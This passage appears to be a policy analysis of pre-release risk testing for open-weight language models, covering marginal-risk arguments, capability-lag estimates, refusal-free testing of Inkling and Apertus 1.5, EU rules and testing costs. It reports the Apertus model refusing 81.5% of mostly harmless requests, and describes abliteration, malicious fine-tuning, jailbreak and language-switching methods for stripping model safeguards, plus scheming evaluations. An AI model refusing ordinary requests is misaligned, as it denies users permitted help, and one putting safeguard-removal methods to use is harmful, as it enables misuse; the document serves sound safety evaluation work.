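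An assessor could instead compare every release with the models available on a fixed date. The five releases would then show gains of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 points, which would make the trend clear. But the developer of the fifth release could fairly object that models already public provided 12 of its 15 points.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI (the developer of GLM-5.3), uses both kinds of limit. It recommends the most scrutiny for releases that exceed the best closed models and only light measures for those well below them. This makes sense while the best closed models are safe. But if they score 70% and the danger threshold is 40%, a model at 50% is well below the frontier and still dangerous. The comparison with closed models wouldn't catch such a model, so developers would have to rely on the framework's fixed red lines, which suspend a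 release, and on its recommended review of whether successive releases have added up to a larger risk.

### The case for releasing an equal model

Defenders of open release have a good reply to the cumulative objection. When the fifth developer decides whether to release its model, the fourth is already on thousands of computers. Withholding a fifth model that is no better than the fourth would deprive legitimate users of it without taking anything away from an attacker.

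Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, 2026, four weeks after Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives Ergo a score of 323 on an index of general capability and Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 337. If Kimi K3.1 Pro were also better at biology after equal tuning, withholding Ergo's weights would probably have prevented very little misuse.

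A release can still add something when it scores the same as an available model. Two models might each answer 54 of 100 questions correctly, but only 40 of the same ones. Someone with both could answer 68 correctly, provided they could tell which model was right. An assessor should therefore check which questions each model gets right as well as how many.

Two equally capable models can also need very different hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report in which the recommended setup for Kimi K3 has 64 or more specialised processors. The best open model that fits on a single processor scores 23 points lower on a general index. A new model that matched Kimi K3 on a single processor would show no added capability in the usual comparison, but far more people would be able to run a model that capable. Wallace and colleagues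 admit that their estimate leaves out how easy a model is to run and fine-tune.

Where an equal model that is already public lowers the added risk of a release, it also lowers the benefits. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but defenders can use the model that is already public. Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks, so a low marginal risk can't settle the decision alone.

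The argument also does not support a release by the first developer to publish weights above the threshold. If two companies hold equally dangerous models, the first to release adds all of the risk, and the second can then claim to add none. A developer worried about competition may treat a rival's expected release as if it had already happened, and its own release may then lead the rival to release too.

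### A baseline that keeps rising

Several groups estimated in 2026 how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed models. Epoch AI and Raschka used indexes that combine many general tests, while Mozilla used the length of tasks models can complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered only cybersecurity.

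| Estimate | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 3 months |

The lag probably isn't shrinking everywhere. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag in general capability at 3 months, slightly less than its 2026 estimate. AISI found that the cybersecurity lag had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months during 2025, but Barry's later estimate, based on different tests, is near the top of AISI's new range. AISI also notes that it made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. This is a mild form of the bias in the gpt-oss comparison.

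None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. A developer that wants to claim its model adds no biological risk has to test the existing models itself, without refusals and with the same tools.

Even a constant lag means that released weights improve about as fast as closed ones. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025 without publishing its weights, scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. Had OpenAI published them, they would have been about 4 points ahead of Qwen3 Thinking. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 had reached 151.6, so publishing GPT-5 then would have added little general capability. GPT-5 itself would have been no less dangerous. (The margins of error are several points wide, so the exact order is uncertain.)

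A rule based only on marginal risk therefore tends to delay dangerous releases rather than prevent them. A developer that holds back a model until equally capable weights are public may wait only a few months if other developers keep publishing. AISI regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare, though a few months helps much more in cybersecurity than in biology.

Developers could keep weights above a certain level of danger from becoming public only if they set an absolute limit and nearly every developer capable of reaching it complied. Once one developer had published weights above the limit, the others could again argue that their own releases would add no further danger.

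## What developers have tested before release and what rules ask for

A developer can't keep to an absolute limit without knowing what its model can do once someone removes its refusals. Few developers that have released weights have published evidence that they checked this before release.

The widest count comes from a RAND study, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026). Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues checked the evaluation practices behind 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four criteria. One family met all four and most met none. The researchers argue that existing practices mostly suit hosted models and miss risks specific to released weights, and they propose evaluations proportionate to those risks.

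RAND's summary doesn't name the successful model family, but gpt-oss is the most likely candidate. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, and Casper also worked on the RAND study.

A review of published documents can miss a lot, because a developer may have tested its model carefully and published nothing, or tested it badly and published one vague sentence. The count also gives every family equal weight, so a small model that could hardly help anyone cause harm counts as much as one near the frontier. Actual testing is therefore probably somewhat better than the published record shows. But an unreported test gives outsiders no reason to trust the release, and other developers can't learn from it.

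In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues also found no evidence in public disclosures that the leading developers of released weights tested them rigorously. Another review of public information, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), lists the weights of GLM-4.6 and the Qwen3 family as fully released with no tamper-resistant safeguards.

Outsiders can run the missing tests after release. The Next Web reported on one such evaluation, which found that GLM-5.2, a later Z.AI model, was much further behind the frontier on safety than on capability. People already had the weights by then, so the evaluation came too late to inform that release, though it could inform the next one.

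### Inkling

Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in July 2026, too late to be included in RAND's count. The company ran its own evaluations, brought in outside testers, and fine-tuned both models to stop refusing requests.

The company's internal evaluations tested what both models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The evaluations also covered ordinary misuse, including tasks where the models used tools. A separate set paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The company reports that both models performed similarly to other open-weight models.

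Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to its model. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Only FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks, so the biological result had just one outside check. Thinking Machines doesn't say whether FAR.AI received a refusal-free variant, but FAR.AI built the Safety Gap Toolkit and could easily have made its own if it had the weights.

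Thinking Machines presents the fine-tuning study as a way to elicit worst-case capabilities, but the training, as described, optimised the variants to comply with harmful requests, not to be good at biology. That makes them refusal-free variants. Biology training added little to gpt-oss, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the same would be true of Inkling.

The company reports that the refusal-free variants gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It gives no scores, margins of error or training budget, so outsiders can't tell whether "comparable" means 1 point apart or 10, or how much effort the company put into training the variants.

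It also doesn't say whether it removed refusals from the comparison models. Leaving them in would have made Inkling look more dangerous than it was, so this omission is less worrying than the missing scores.

Thinking Machines based its decision on marginal risk, reasoning that people could already download models at least as strong in these areas. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use. This improves on OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss, which left out ease of use. But Thinking Machines names no absolute level of capability that would have stopped the release, and it accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

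### Apertus 1.5

The developers of Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, give a fuller account of their refusal-free testing. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS lead the project, which publishes its training data and code along with the weights. The models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report making an abliterated version of every release candidate and testing it alongside the original. They also gave outside evaluators access to the abliterated versions. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested hacking, the federal Spiez Laboratory tested help with weapons, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed overall risk. A single serious and likely danger could have blocked the release.

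The finished models refuse so much that testing them alone would have revealed little. On a set of mostly harmless requests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, the 8B model refused 81.5%, compared with 3.6% at an earlier stage of its training. Its refusals were also easy to get around, with jailbreaks written by people succeeding 31.5% of the time, compared with 1.3% for direct harmful requests. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main protection against misuse is the models' limited capability.

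The project also published the earlier checkpoints, including the one that refused only 3.6% of those requests, so a person who wants a model that refuses less may not need to abliterate one. Developers that publish several stages of training should test all of them, or at least a refusal-free variant of the most capable one.

The abliterated models produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but none of the recipes the evaluators examined had enough information for someone to build the weapon at home, or added anything to what is on the web. Evaluators tested the models in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and the models refused less often in Serbian. Switching languages is an easy form of elicitation, and an assessor who tested only in English would have missed the lower refusal rate in Serbian.

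Xu and colleagues compared the abliterated Apertus models with other abliterated models of the same size and found that Apertus was no more compliant with requests related to child sexual abuse. The comparison is fair because abliteration had removed refusals from both sets of models.

Biology is the weakest part of the assessment. Xu and colleagues assume a moderately sophisticated attacker working at home, and they exclude making biological weapons because it needs specialised equipment. A trained biologist with access to a laboratory already has much of that equipment. Spiez Laboratory's evaluation covered biological capabilities in principle, but Xu and colleagues don't report its findings separately.

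Apertus's developers consider such tests important for frontier models but not a primary concern for medium-sized ones like theirs. This is reasonable, and their benchmark results support it better than the home attacker does. The 70B Apertus model scored 56.7% on the hazardous-knowledge questions in WMDP, and Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B scored 57.1%, so Apertus probably added little hazardous knowledge to what people could already download. But a multiple-choice score is weak evidence about practical troubleshooting, and a short biology test on the abliterated models would have been more convincing.

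Another limitation is elicitation, since Xu and colleagues don't describe training the models for a dangerous domain. Orange Cyberdefense found the models much less useful for hacking than other common open-weight models, partly because they didn't follow output formats reliably enough for automation. Fine-tuning can often fix formatting, so a determined group might get more out of the weights than the testers did. The published benchmark tables cover only ordinary checkpoints, so readers can't check whether abliteration damaged the models and made their recipes worse.

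The table compares these two assessments with OpenAI's.

| Model | Refusals removed | Trained for a dangerous domain | Outsiders tested a refusal-free variant | Results published for that variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Biology and cybersecurity | Yes | Scores |
| Inkling | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Conclusions only |
| Apertus 1.5 | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Conclusions only |

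All three developers concluded that they could release their models. Refusal-free tests may produce alarming results more often than these cases suggest, because a developer that got such a result would probably keep the weights private and might never mention the test.

### Binding rules and voluntary ones

The European Union's AI Act has placed binding obligations on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and providers of the most advanced models have to evaluate systemic risks, meaning dangers that could spread widely through society (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*). Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its provider from this duty. But the Act sets the duty in general terms and doesn't specify testing a refusal-free variant of the model.

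It also covers a limited set of models. The Act as adopted presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The 70B Apertus model, whose abliterated versions the Swiss project tested, falls below that threshold. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^24 operations. Regulators can still designate a model on other grounds.

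The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail on how to test. Signing it is one way for a provider to show that it complies with the AI Act. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories agree to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, with methods such as fine-tuning. They also agree to give evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists.

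To match what misusers can do with released weights, a signatory has to test the model with its refusals removed, because nearly any misuser can remove them or download a version from someone who has. How much more the signatory should do depends on which misusers it considers relevant. If it is worried only about novices, it could stop there, but if it is worried about a skilled group, it would also have to train the model in biology.

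The access commitment is weaker because it covers only versions that exist, so a developer that never makes a helpful-only version has none to hand over. This gap matters most for hosted models, since outside evaluators who receive the weights can remove the refusals themselves. A regulator could also reasonably read the elicitation commitment as requiring developers who release weights to make a refusal-free variant, given how little it costs.

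EU law also limits how much testing regulators can demand. The European Commission describes three legal steps for deciding whether an evaluation is proportionate. First, the evaluation must provide enough information about a specific risk (suitability). Regulators then compare it with less burdensome evaluations that would be about as informative (necessity). Finally, they weigh its benefits against its burdens (balancing). According to Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, those burdens include computing, development effort and disruption to deployment.

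The gpt-oss study shows how these steps might apply to released weights. A regulator could reject OpenAI's written test about biological threats as unsuitable for a model that still refuses every question, even though the test costs little. The same test would easily pass all three steps if it were run on a variant that doesn't refuse, because any less burdensome test would have revealed less.

Whether to require worst-case training is harder to judge. OpenAI gained little from a large effort, but it learned this by doing the training, and a regulator has to decide beforehand. Requiring the training would make sense when the refusal-free variant already scores close to the danger threshold, because a few more points could change the release decision.

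The United States relies on voluntary measures. Its standards agency has published guidance on misuse risk, NIST AI 800-1, which doesn't bind developers. The government also started a voluntary safety review for AI models in 2026. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, which would leave out both American models and the Chinese models that American companies use widely. Little about the programme is public, so this account may be incomplete. The exclusion would be hard to defend on safety grounds, since nobody can recall released weights.

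Developers' own frameworks are also voluntary, and their coverage differs. OpenAI applied its threshold for High capability to a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss, which is the right variant to compare with a limit for released weights. The framework Z.AI helped write sets fixed red lines for open-weight models. Thinking Machines has promised a more detailed framework that includes conditions for stopping a release. Such commitments can be more specific than a law, but the developers that wrote them can change them.

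*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives some of the clearest advice, calling for malicious fine-tuning tests, but it is a research agenda and is not binding. A developer can agree with it and still publish weights after testing only the version that refuses harmful requests.

None of these measures deals well with versions that other people make after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a developer evaluates one specific model, while people may use modified versions that would have failed the same evaluation, and nobody has to test those versions first. Public repositories host millions of models, many of them modified from relatively few original releases, so regulators can't realistically find and test every one. The original developer is much better placed to make the most likely modifications and test them before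 release.

### Cost for small developers

Removing a model's refusals is cheap, but doing it thoroughly can cost more than the usual figures. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of modification in 40 settings each, so running the full set of attacks on one model takes 360 runs. A long fine-tuning run on a 6.9-billion-parameter model costs an estimated $50, so 360 of them would cost $18,000. Most runs would be shorter and cheaper, but a 70-billion-parameter model would cost roughly ten times as much, or up to $180,000.

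That is a lot for a university group but not much compared with the cost of training. The logged training runs for Apertus 1.5 used about 2 million processor-hours. One per cent of that, 20,000 hours, would cost $40,000 to $60,000 at $2 to $3 an hour. That budget wouldn't pay for the full search on a 70-billion-parameter model, but it would pay for dozens of long runs, probably enough to find a variant that refuses almost nothing and still works well.

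Shared tools reduce the engineering work further. The Safety Gap Toolkit and TamperBench both provide code for modifying a model and measuring the result, so a small team doesn't have to build its own. Common methods would also make results easier to compare. Hossain and colleagues complain that researchers use different attacks, assumptions about attackers and measures of success. Casper and colleagues add that even an ordinary fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, number of steps and training algorithm. They list choosing which attacks to run with limited compute as an unsolved problem.

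These tools don't supply biologists, however, and expert time may be the larger expense. Neither toolkit can check whether a long answer about a failed laboratory procedure is right. The Apertus project had help from government laboratories, which a start-up may not have. Governments could offer the same help to other small developers. This would cost public money, but the experts could reuse their questions and compare refusal-free results from many models.

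A proportionate duty would also let most small developers stop testing early. They could remove the refusals, add a browser and compare the result with the best refusal-free model already available. If the new model fell well short of both that model and the danger threshold, they could skip the expensive training. The duty has to depend on the model's capability rather than the company's size, because a start-up with 50 employees that releases a frontier model creates the same danger as a large company that releases it.

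Testing also takes time. OpenAI allowed about three weeks for changes that reviewers suggested to its gpt-oss study. Raschka estimated in December 2026 that Amazon's Ergo trailed the best closed models by 177 days. Three more weeks of testing would have increased that gap to 198 days, a real commercial disadvantage but hardly a prohibitive one. The same delay could matter much more to a company racing a rival to release a nearly identical model.

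Some objections concern the value of openness as well as the cost of testing. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that open weights let many more people find flaws and develop safeguards. It favours protections tied to demonstrated risk. Nvidia has a commercial interest in people running their own models, but the argument has merit, and the Apertus project's publicly documented training is a good example of what openness allows. The argument is still compatible with refusal-free testing, because a developer can only demonstrate a risk, or its absence, by testing the version of the model that would pose it.

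### Making and sharing a dangerous variant

To test how dangerous a model is, a developer has to create a variant that doesn't refuse requests, which it would never want to release. Someone could steal this variant, or an employee of an outside evaluator could leak it.

If a developer goes on to publish a model's weights, an earlier leak of the refusal-free variant adds little risk, since others would make their own within days. A leak is more dangerous if the test goes badly and the developer decides against release, because the leaked copy would then be the only public version of a model its developer considers too dangerous. A developer should therefore protect the variant during testing as if it had already decided not to release the model.

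A worst-case fine-tuned variant needs stronger and longer protection than the ordinary weights. Few groups could reproduce OpenAI's training, so a leaked copy could give many people capabilities they could not have obtained from the ordinary weights. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned gpt-oss variants private even after publishing the original model. A developer could also delete the variant after the assessment, but would have to repeat the training to test it against better methods later.

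Outside evaluators don't always need a copy of the weights. OpenAI supplied SecureBio with a refusal-free variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without publishing its weights, and developers of open-weight models could give evaluators similar access. If the variant stays on the developer's servers, the developer can log every request and end access afterwards. But evaluators with hosted access can't modify the weights in ways the developer didn't think of, although hosted fine-tuning would give them some of that freedom. For small models, evaluators could instead run the weights on an isolated computer in a secure laboratory.

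Evaluators also have reason to keep their tests private. A developer that sees the questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the questions may contain hazardous information. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) considers both this concern and the developer's wish to protect its model. It notes that developers of closed models have strong reasons to prevent the theft of weights that may cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A developer about to release its weights has much less reason to withhold them from a trusted evaluator, apart from the variants it has made more dangerous.

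### How much of the results to keep secret

Xu and colleagues withhold their manual test criteria because malicious people could use them, but offer the full review report on request. Keeping the criteria private is sensible because a detailed list of what a useful answer about a weapon must contain would be nearly as helpful as the answer.

That reason doesn't apply to most of what outsiders need to know. OpenAI published scores for several variants of gpt-oss without publishing the hazardous answers, and Thinking Machines could do the same for Inkling. It could also say how it trained the refusal-free variants, how many requests they still refused, and whether it treated the comparison models the same way, none of which would help anyone build a weapon.

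Casper and colleagues argue that openness matters for methods and evaluations as well as weights. They found that safeguards are hard to compare when model cards omit details such as how much data a developer filtered. The same problem affects refusal-free tests when developers report only that their models are "comparable" to existing ones.

Some results may be too sensitive to publish, such as a finding that a model is especially good at one stage of making a weapon. A developer can show these to a regulator or an independent reviewer instead. METR's review of gpt-oss shows that outside review can improve a study, but OpenAI set the review's scope, had to approve what METR published and kept its danger thresholds private. Outsiders would have much better grounds for trusting results they aren't allowed to see if the reviewer could see the thresholds before testing starts and publish its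 own verdict without the developer's approval.
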